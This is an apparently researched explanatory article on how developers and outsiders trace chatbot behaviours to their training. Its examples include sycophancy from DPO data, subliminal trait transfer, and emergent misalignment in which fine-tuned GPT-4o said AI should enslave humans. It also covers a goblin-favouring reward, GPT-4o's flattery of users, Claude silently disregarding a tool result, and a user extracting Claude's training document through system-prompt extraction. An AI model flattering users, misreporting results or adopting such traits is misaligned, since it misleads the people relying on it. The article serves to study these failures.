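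Larger models are often more sycophantic, so size rather than sycophancy could be the cause. The OLMo 2 family helps separate the two because its 7-billion-parameter model gives in more often than its 32-billion-parameter one (46% compared with 27%). The student's rate was 18% when the smaller model wrote the chosen answers and 12% when the larger one did, which favors sycophancy as the explanation. But Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, and choosing its answers over the smaller model's still raised the student's rate to 24.5%.

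The high R² is also largely due to one writer, Qwen3-0.6B, whose very low rate produces extreme ratios. Counting the original pair, six of the 16 combinations include it. For the other ten, the rates in the paper's tables give a correlation of only about 0.43, or an R² of 0.18. Knowing the writers therefore predicted the outcome well only when they differed enormously.

### Why filtering failed

The researchers then tried to remove the behavior by filtering out training pairs with the probe that had traced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 to particular pairs. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs hardly changed the sycophancy rate.

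They also tried *logit-linear selection*, which scores each pair by how much a system prompt would increase a model's preference for the chosen answer. As the system prompt, they used an instruction to yield to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random ones did.

Results for random subsets of the Qwen pairs explain these failures. Training on 10,000 pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 14%, 50,000 gave 27%, and 75,000 gave 31%, about the same as the official DPO model. A developer could delete more than 70% of the full dataset at random and the model would still be about as sycophantic. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so there is no small group of bad examples to find. An investigator who concluded from the failed filtering that the DPO data were harmless would have been wrong.

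### The record of who wrote which answer

The names of the two models that wrote the answers explained more of the behavior here than the text of the 260,000 pairs did. The researchers could use those names only because the Olmo team had recorded them.

The preference data for Tülu 3, an earlier open model, don't record which model wrote each answer, so the researchers couldn't calculate the average sycophancy of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. DPO had lowered Tülu 3's sycophancy rate from 11% to 7%. When the researchers kept its prompts but had the two Qwen models write new answers, DPO raised the rate to 27%. Training on the same prompts could therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which models wrote the answers.

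Suppose that DPO raises the share of a chatbot's answers that oppose the drinks tax from 40% to 78%, even though all the preference pairs are about recipes and spreadsheets. An investigator can put the tax questions to the models that wrote the answers in those pairs. If the model that wrote the chosen answers opposes the tax 70% of the time, and the model that wrote the rejected answers does so 10% of the time, that difference is a promising explanation for the shift. The investigator could test it by reversing the labels and retraining. It is still unknown whether a stance on taxes spreads this way, because these experiments covered one behavior in students with 7 or 8 billion weights.

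### Subliminal learning

Olmo 3's preference pairs were at least ordinary conversations. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data that appear to have nothing to do with it, such as lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance with a system prompt that tells it to love owls.
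2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student says "owl" more often than before. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes how harmful traits can spread too. Students trained on numbers from malicious teachers gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. One outside expert suspected that the filter had missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't match them to a trait better than chance.

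The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from very similar base models. This suggests that the numbers contain patterns specific to one model, which do not have the same effect on a different one.

### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Much of the later work uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original table of weights W₀ and trains two much thinner tables, A and B:

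W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r sets how thin LoRA's two matrices are, and α scales the change they make to the layer's weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers for it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends heavily on the LoRA rank. Qwen2.5-7B named cats in 9.5% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats, it named them in 39% of answers at rank 8 but only 1.2% at rank 256. Fine-tuning all the weights passed on no preference.

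The effect also depended on the system prompt. The researchers had trained the student with Qwen's default system prompt, and when they tested it without that prompt, the preference fell from 39% to 2.6%. Applying the LoRA changes only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in that prompt recovered most of the preference. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of particular settings.

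In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the trait passes to the student through a shift in the teacher's activations. A system prompt about cats shifts them in a roughly constant direction, which makes the teacher favor cats and slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns the same shift, so it also comes to favor cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Traits also failed to transfer when their direction did not change the original model's preferences. But these researchers too found no transfer in any of three models when they fine-tuned all the weights.

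*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tests whether the numbers carry any meaning. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. If learned associations like this carried the trait, random noise in the weights should weaken the effect. Hadley and Gultepe added noise to a model and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. With the noise, the change in preference was 1.9 times as large for a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large for a Llama model. This is good evidence that accidental features of the weights carry much of the signal. The experiment doesn't test the claim about LoRA, because every student was trained with LoRA.

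The two mechanisms aren't fully consistent with each other. Hadley and Gultepe found that students didn't reproduce a steering vector when their teachers had a system prompt, while Blank and colleagues found that they did. The results may differ because the teams calculated the vector differently. Hadley and Gultepe used prompts like "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the system prompt itself.

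The transfer can be non-semantic and still depend on LoRA, since one claim is about how it works and the other about when it occurs. LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier, but later experiments suggest that it isn't necessary. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, but when other researchers tuned the rate separately for each rank, the trait transferred at low ranks too. With 250,000 lists of numbers, transfer occurred at every rank, and with up to a million, it also occurred when all the model's weights were trained.

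The dispute has little bearing on Olmo 3's sycophancy. Those DPO runs changed all the weights, and the teachers were Qwen models, so the result required neither LoRA nor a shared base model.

### The student may acquire a related trait

A student may not acquire exactly the same trait as its teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favorite color, animal or city and measured how the student's probability of naming each of 30 options changed. In 75% of cases, some other option, often a similar one, gained more than the teacher's favorite.

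A student model can shift more toward things related to its teacher's preference than toward the preference itself. For example, one teacher preferred the color vermilion. Its student was only about 1.2 times as likely as a control student to name vermilion but about 500 times as likely to name scarlet, and the increase for red was even larger. These experiments used rank-8 LoRA and students that shared their teacher's base model, so the pattern may differ in other setups. Still, anyone who suspects that a teacher passed on its opposition to a drinks tax should also ask both models about related policies, such as taxes on alcohol or fast food.

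### Labels and selection can carry a trait too

Ordinary text can also transmit traits subliminally. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text can spread positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism, Stalin and Ronald Reagan between different model families. Ordinary language may contain faint associations that many models share, which would explain why it transfers traits between families when lists of numbers don't. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) finds that traits can pass through faithful paraphrases even under strict controls on their meaning. Rewording suspicious data is therefore unreliable, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that student models still acquired the trait in many of its tests.

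The model that grades the answers can also influence the student's preferences. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge model that preferred a certain animal labeled which answers were better. Training on its labels tended to increase the student's preference for that animal, and training on the reversed labels tended to reduce it. A complete record therefore has to identify the grader of the answers as well as their writer.

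Sometimes neither the writer nor the grader has the trait. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduced logit-linear selection to show that choosing a subset of an ordinary dataset can be enough. For a prompt x with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the score under a system prompt s is:

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

Suppose the system prompt s is the shopkeeper line. If the difference in log-probability between two answers about spreadsheets is 3 with the line and 1 without it, the pair scores 2. Training a student model on the highest-scoring pairs can make it act as if it had the system prompt. This behavior comes from the rule that selected the pairs, so it can appear even if every pair is harmless and the original writers have no view on the tax.

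Unlike the effect with numbers, this one also occurs in students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method for auditing such data. SALVE searches for a system prompt that would explain the preferences in a dataset, and it recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait. An investigator who has the data but no record of how the developer selected it could use such a prompt as a lead.

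### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the training data display a fault, but the model learns a much broader one. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Later studies cited by Nief and colleagues found the effect in several model families and sizes.

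A reader who searched those 6,000 examples for hostility toward humans would have found only code. Finding the security holes wouldn't have been enough to predict the broad misalignment either, because training on the same kind of code didn't produce it when the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model's apparent intention toward the user therefore mattered, and that depends on the request as well as the code.

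One explanation, from MIT lecture notes, is that such data amplify tendencies the model already has. Pretraining data contain many malicious characters, and such a character might write secretly insecure code. Fine-tuning on such code could make the whole character more likely, including opinions that appear nowhere in the fine-tuning data. Studies of activations support this account. Blank and colleagues cite work that links emergent misalignment to a single direction in a model's activations, similar to the persona vectors that researchers use to track character traits.

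If this explanation is right, both stages of training are causes, because pretraining supplied the character and the insecure code brought it out. The code is much easier to remove, because the fault is concentrated in examples that a reader can recognize. In Rosser and Lee's test, a judge eliminated the misalignment by removing risky financial advice. Someone investigating a hostile chatbot should therefore search the fine-tuning data for any kind of bad conduct, including bad code and bad advice, and retrain without it.

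## Training code, reward signals and other records of the training run

The records of a training run include the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning and the scores they received. Developers of commercial models rarely publish these records. Two of the best-documented explanations of a chatbot's odd behavior, both from OpenAI, depend on them.

### What training code specifies

Training code consists of the programs and settings that produce the weights from the data. It specifies the objective, the order of the training stages, the document filtering rules, the learning rate and, in RL, the reward formula.

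The choice and order of training methods can change a model's politics as much as the data can. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, researchers trained base models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They used SFT, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RL method. One Llama 3.1 model got SFT and GRPO on a balanced set of answers, then DPO on a set in which 60% of the answers were Democratic. It sided with Democrats on 77% of the questions where it agreed with either party. When DPO came before GRPO, that share was only 74%, even though 80% of the answers in the last stage were Democratic, so comparing the datasets alone would have led to the opposite prediction.

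A GRPO program has the model write several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and gives each answer an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the drinks-tax chatbot writes four answers to a question during training. Three neutral answers score 0.60 each, and one that opposes the tax scores 0.80. The opposing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the opposing answer had scored only 0.62, the advantages would be the same, because the code divides by the standard deviation of the four scores. The line of code that does this can therefore turn a small difference in reward into a large update to the weights.

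If all four answers score the same, the group has no effect. The researchers suggest that GRPO did less after DPO because the model had become so confident that it gave nearly the same answer every time, and the rewards rarely differed.

### What the code leaves out

For mathematics, the reward code may contain the whole scoring rule, such as a comparison with the correct answer. For tone or politics, the code often passes each answer to a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The code may show, for example, that the reward model's score makes up 70% of the total reward, but not whether opposing a tax raises that score.

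| Record | What it can show about the drinks-tax chatbot | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The order of the stages, the filters, the share of each reward in the total | Which answers score highly |
| Reward model | Whether opposing the tax raises an answer's score | Whether the chatbot wrote such answers during training |
| Logged answers and scores | When opposition became more common, and which reward favored it | Whether it would have spread without that reward |
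| A second run without the reward | Whether the reward was a training cause | Which individual answers taught the stance |

### Why the random seed matters

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes how the seed affects fine-tuning by changing the order of the training batches and the starting values of any new weights. In RL, it also changes which answers the model writes. That difference can grow, because a reward can only reinforce a phrase that the model has used. If a phrase appears early in one run and scores well, the model uses it more and the reward reinforces it again, while in another run the phrase may never appear.

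The researchers who compared training methods repeated their experiments on party politics with three seeds. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the methods. At 7.6 points, the difference between two runs with the same code and data has a standard deviation of √2 × 7.6, or about 10.7 points. A developer who changes the reward, trains once and sees the stance move by 10 points therefore has little evidence that the new reward caused the change. Reducing the standard error of the comparison to 3 points would take about 13 runs of each version.

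The random seed used in fine-tuning usually affects a model's behavior less than the choice of pretrained model does. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two open models three times each, with different seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to prefer a "90% survival rate" to a "10% mortality rate". Scores varied somewhat between seeds, but models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

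Pretraining also uses random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged, and then, only in the larger models, slowly converged again. Agreement was less reliable for rare words and for content words such as nouns. A habit of using an odd noun could therefore easily differ between otherwise identical runs, especially in the small models that outsiders can afford to train.

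### Goblins in the Codex prompt

In April 2026, users found an odd instruction in the system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it appeared twice and barred GPT-5.5 from talking about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction was meant to suppress a habit the model already had, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a training reward.

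The post includes a command that starts Codex without the lines that mention goblins, so anyone can test how well the instruction in those lines suppresses the habit. The command deletes whole lines, including anything else in them. Almost all the evidence about where the habit came from, however, is in OpenAI's own records.

OpenAI first measured the habit after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming at the time. The rise helps to date the change but doesn't explain it. Only OpenAI can count words across ChatGPT's traffic, but outsiders could have put the same questions to GPT-5.1 and its predecessor. That would have been a cleaner comparison, because people may ask a new model different things.

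### From a personality to a reward

The next clue came after the launch of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The number of mentions per response was therefore much higher than in the rest of ChatGPT:

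(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Only OpenAI could divide its traffic by personality. The 78-fold difference comes from observational data, so some of it may be due to the users, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. But mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, which suggests that the prompt was an immediate cause. The prompt can't have been the only cause, because a third of the mentions came from responses without it.

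OpenAI published most of the prompt, so outsiders can test part of this explanation by adding the text to an API request and counting how often the model mentions goblins. Repeating the test on a model from before GPT-5.1 would be especially useful. If the older model rarely mentioned goblins with the same prompt, something in the newer model's training must have contributed.

OpenAI then had Codex search the answers the model had written during RL and compare those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That percentage requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21). Even with only 21, a reward unaffected by these words would produce a split this lopsided only about 3% of the time, assuming the datasets were independent.

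The figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, although with a formula like GRPO's even a small difference could have a large effect. It also doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favor a playful style. Replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the same answers and scoring them again would separate the two explanations. Only OpenAI has the reward model, and the company hasn't reported running such a test.

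### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins in other conversations. It counted creature words at different points in training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

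The Nerdy reward could plausibly have made goblins more common in ordinary conversations too, because the same weights produce both Nerdy and ordinary answers. However, another reward in the same run could have raised both rates. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training from the same checkpoint without the Nerdy reward and count mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI doesn't report having done this, and nobody outside the company could.

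A behavior rewarded in one setting doesn't always spread to others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded an open-weight model for answering harmful requests written as math problems and penalized it for answering the same requests written in plain language. The model learned to answer the math versions but still refused nearly all the plain ones. If no reward penalized creature words outside the Nerdy personality, that may be one reason mentions of goblins spread.

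OpenAI also describes how the habit can pass from one model to the next. Developers use some of the answers a model writes during RL as SFT examples, so the next model can learn to imitate a phrase that earned a high reward. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

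GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt. But finding goblins in the SFT data doesn't show that those examples taught GPT-5.5 the habit. Rosser and Lee removed the examples most closely linked to several of Olmo 3's habits, and most of the habits remained. GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been in use. Retraining GPT-5.5 without the creature examples would show how much they added, but OpenAI reports no such run.

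For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. Outsiders can count mentions of goblins in the output of GPT-5.5 and of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. If the mentions have disappeared, outsiders won't know whether the cause was removing the reward, filtering the data or some unrelated difference between the models. The Nerdy reward is still very likely a cause of the mentions in training, because the personality data, the scores and the counts during training all support this explanation.

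### Guessing at a reward from outside

Researchers can sometimes infer what a reward favors without having access to it. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models use much more after training on human feedback, and found that human evaluators preferred texts with many of these words to texts with fewer. Human feedback is therefore a likely cause of the overuse, although the study could not determine whether the evaluators' backgrounds or the nature of the task explained their preference.

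This approach works when the reward reflects a preference other people share. It would probably have failed with the goblins, because the reward was for one optional personality and outsiders had little reason to suspect that reward existed.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

A year earlier, outsiders had wrongly blamed a line in ChatGPT's system prompt for a change in its behavior. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Late on April 27, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the earlier model.

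OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared leaked copies from before and after the fix. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery". Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the old instruction did not cause the unintended effects, although it had looked like the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer.

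An older copy of the prompt would have prevented this mistake by showing that the line was there before the behavior began. Such a line can't explain the change by itself, though it could have made the new model's flattery worse. From the two prompts alone, outsiders could infer only that OpenAI considered the flattery a fault and expected an instruction to reduce it.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said little more than that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave details of the training. The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

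A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary reward and 0.4 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has a share w of the total, the scores are:

candid = 0.7(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w

The candid answer scores higher overall as long as w is below 0.2. At w = 0.3, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.61. Each reward still scores the answers the same way. The result reversed because w changed in the training code, and reading the system prompt would not reveal its value.

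OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report training a version without the thumbs reward. Restoring the old model showed that the cause was somewhere in the update, but not which changes were responsible, because it reversed all of them at once. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so the cause may have been a combination. Testing every combination of just the three changes listed above would take eight versions of the model.

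Memory is one of the factors whose effect on sycophancy is uncertain. Willison (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that he had been suspicious of ChatGPT's new memory feature. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI had all the code, rewards and data, but still missed the model's sycophancy before launch. Its pre-release tests didn't measure sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results.

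### Tracing a behavior to single answers in RL

The goblin audit linked a behavior to a reward. Identifying which answers taught the behavior is harder, even with full access. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested this with BehaviorTrace, a set of experiments in which the cause is known in advance.

Nautiyal taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model was briefly trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ten examples, then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps of GRPO, the program randomly selected half of the answers and gave a large bonus to those that contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should rank the answers that received this bonus highest.

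Retraining showed that the boosted answers helped cause the behavior. In an earlier, similar experiment, removing them lowered its rate by 15 to 35 percentage points, depending on the seed, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

The attribution methods compare the training gradient with a gradient for producing "QZXBT". As a control, Nautiyal ranked the answers by the size of the training gradient alone, which contains no information about the behavior.

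| Result | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts that produced "QZXBT" after training | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Boosted answers among the top-ranked, best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Boosted answers among the top-ranked, gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Boosted answers expected by chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The targeted methods found boosted answers at more than four times the chance rate, but the control, gradient size, did slightly better on two of the three seeds. This is because GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group get equal rewards, and the bonus created differences between rewards. Large gradients therefore mark the steps at which the model learned something, whatever it was. When Nautiyal looked only at those steps, no method did much better than random ranking.

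Part of the problem was that all the answers in a step shared one gradient. Nautiyal next calculated a separate gradient for each answer and corrected for the answer's fluency. The results differed between seeds, so a single run could have led to a report of success or failure. The targeted method beat chance on seeds 1 and 2, while gradient size beat it on seeds 0 and 2. When Nautiyal generated a new set of answers from the seed 1 model, the targeted method no longer did clearly better than chance.

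One result held for all three seeds. The gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in the expected direction, but in the gradient for a whole answer, the contributions of the other words obscured this signal. Scoring short passages may therefore work better than scoring whole answers. It's unclear whether this would help with a political stance, which is usually spread over many sentences. BehaviorTrace covers only one small model, one RL method and one made-up word.

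The training logs in this experiment kept only hashes of the answers, which are short codes computed from the text, so Nautiyal couldn't recover the original answers and had to use new ones to test single answers. A developer who wants to trace a behavior learned in RL should save the text of the answers along with their scores.

### Published statements of intent

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, which can help explain a stance that the developer intended. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out rules and default behaviors, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation". The Model Spec leaves out training details, but it helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". When GPT-4o became sycophantic, for example, outsiders knew that this was a bug because the Model Spec discouraged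 sycophancy, but they didn't know what had caused it.

OpenAI gives four reasons why a model may depart from the document:

- The company may not yet have trained the model on the latest version.
- Training may accidentally teach something that contradicts it.
- Training can't cover every situation.
- The model may generalize from its training in an unintended way.

If the Model Spec asked for balance on taxes and a chatbot still opposed the drinks tax in 80 of 100 answers, any of these could be the reason.

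A rule added to OpenAI's Model Spec after a model's release can't explain how that model behaves, so an investigator should use a version from before the release. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several revisions to the spec, most recently on August 18, 2026. OpenAI also usually writes the spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models.

OpenAI also measures how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89%, but it also graded the answers. The test has 596 prompts for 225 parts of the document, or fewer than three per part, so you can't tell much about any single stance from the overall score.

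Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a more direct role in training. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers, so a preference in the text can affect training. Anthropic also warns readers to expect a gap between its intentions and Claude's actual behavior.

In a small demonstration, Khursheed and colleagues trained an open-weight model on constitutions that included a preference for certain cheeses and for American companies. The original model rarely chose these options, but the trained models almost always did. The constitutions also prohibited causing harm and cheating on tests. When the researchers later rewarded harmful answers and cheating on coding tasks, the models learned to do both. Even an accurate account of the values a developer taught may therefore fail to describe the finished model if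 later training rewarded behavior that conflicted with those values.

A constitution can also have effects that nobody would find by reading it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics. Claude might learn from this rule that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping the user.

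Statements of intent matter most when the dispute is about intent, as it is under the US federal purchasing rules. A published commitment to neutrality is some evidence that a slant was accidental, but it is weak evidence if the developer keeps its rewards and fine-tuning data secret, because outsiders cannot check whether the training matched the commitment.

### The text users recovered from Claude

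Users obtained an early version of Claude's constitution before Anthropic published it. In late 2025, Richard Weiss was extracting the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 when the model produced part of a document about its own character. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss regenerated one response ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical. The full document was about 14,000 tokens long.

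This consistency made it unlikely that the model had invented the text, but it could still have been part of a hidden prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She added that the recovered copies weren't always completely accurate, though most were close to the original.

Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens, which makes it much longer than the text Weiss recovered. The recovered text also begins differently, describing Anthropic's mission as developing AI that is "safe, beneficial, and understandable", while the published one refers to a safe transition through transformative AI. The recovered text is probably the better evidence for studying Opus 4.5, because it is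 closer to what that model learned from.

The recovery shows that Claude's training included the document, but it doesn't show which of Claude's behaviors came from it. Willison suggests that a passage about malicious instructions hidden in other text could help explain why Opus 4.5 resists such instructions better than other models. This is plausible, but testing it would require a version of Claude trained without the passage.

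A model may be able to recite a document it has read many times, but users can't recover a reward this way because the model doesn't read the formula that scores its answers. For example, GPT-5.5 couldn't have recited the reward that favored goblins, however users questioned it.

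## Reading the cause from weights and activations

Outsiders rarely see the records of a training run, but anyone with a model's weights can record every number the model computes while it answers a question. Researchers search these numbers, called activations, for the internal mechanism that produces a behavior. They can test a candidate by changing it and counting again how often the behavior occurs, as an investigator does after deleting a line from a system prompt.

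### Probes, features and circuits

A language model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in that space.

The probes described earlier find such a direction from labeled examples, for instance by subtracting the average activation of one group of answers from that of another. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a stance, but the model may not use that information. The causal test is to change the activations along that direction and see whether the answers change.

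A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d are called *features*, the numbers f measure how active each feature is, and b is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the f values are zero. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "complaints about taxes". They can then strengthen or suppress the feature and measure the effect. An SAE can reveal a mechanism nobody thought to look for, but it may have no feature for the relevant concept, and the label is only an interpretation.

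*Circuit tracing* follows the connections between features to produce an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used one to study why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. The researchers gave Claude an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's result. These are estimates for one answer to one question. Suppressing the "ends in 91" feature and checking whether Claude then reports 492 would directly test whether that feature caused the answer.

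### Steering a model along a direction

In steering, a program adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α weakens it. In a toy model with two numbers per token, activations might average (5, 1) for answers against the drinks tax and (1, 1) for answers in favor, so v = (4, 0). Steering with α = −0.5 then moves a token's activation from (4, 3) to (2, 3).

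Suppose subtracting the direction reduces the chatbot's opposition from 80 answers in 100 to 35, while subtracting a random direction of the same length leaves it at 78. The first direction is then very likely part of the mechanism. The random direction is a necessary control because any large disturbance can change a model's answers.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) steered the political stances of two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the models using a *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE that describes the activations of two models with one dictionary. Their version reserves some features for each model alone. Qwen's included a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries.

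They steered each feature at several strengths on 30 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers for ideology and coherence. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the Party feature made it write propaganda, and weakening the feature produced a more truthful answer. Strengthening the American feature made Llama assert American superiority instead of giving a balanced answer. Each feature had almost no effect on the other model.

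The evidence is better for Qwen's feature than for Llama's American feature, because weakening the latter produced no interpretable change. Adding a direction shows that it can produce a stance, but an investigator has to remove it to learn whether the model's ordinary answers depend on it. Adding a direction can also introduce an unrelated subject. The steered models wrote about the Communist Party or American greatness even when the prompts concerned other countries.

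Some features are easy to interpret but have no clear effect. Qwen had one for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and steering it didn't consistently change the answers. A crosscoder can also miss features. The general Party feature appeared in all five crosscoders trained on this pair of models, the American one in four, and narrower features, such as one for China's claim to Taiwan, in only two or three. Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the mechanism.

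### Why a mechanism doesn't identify its source

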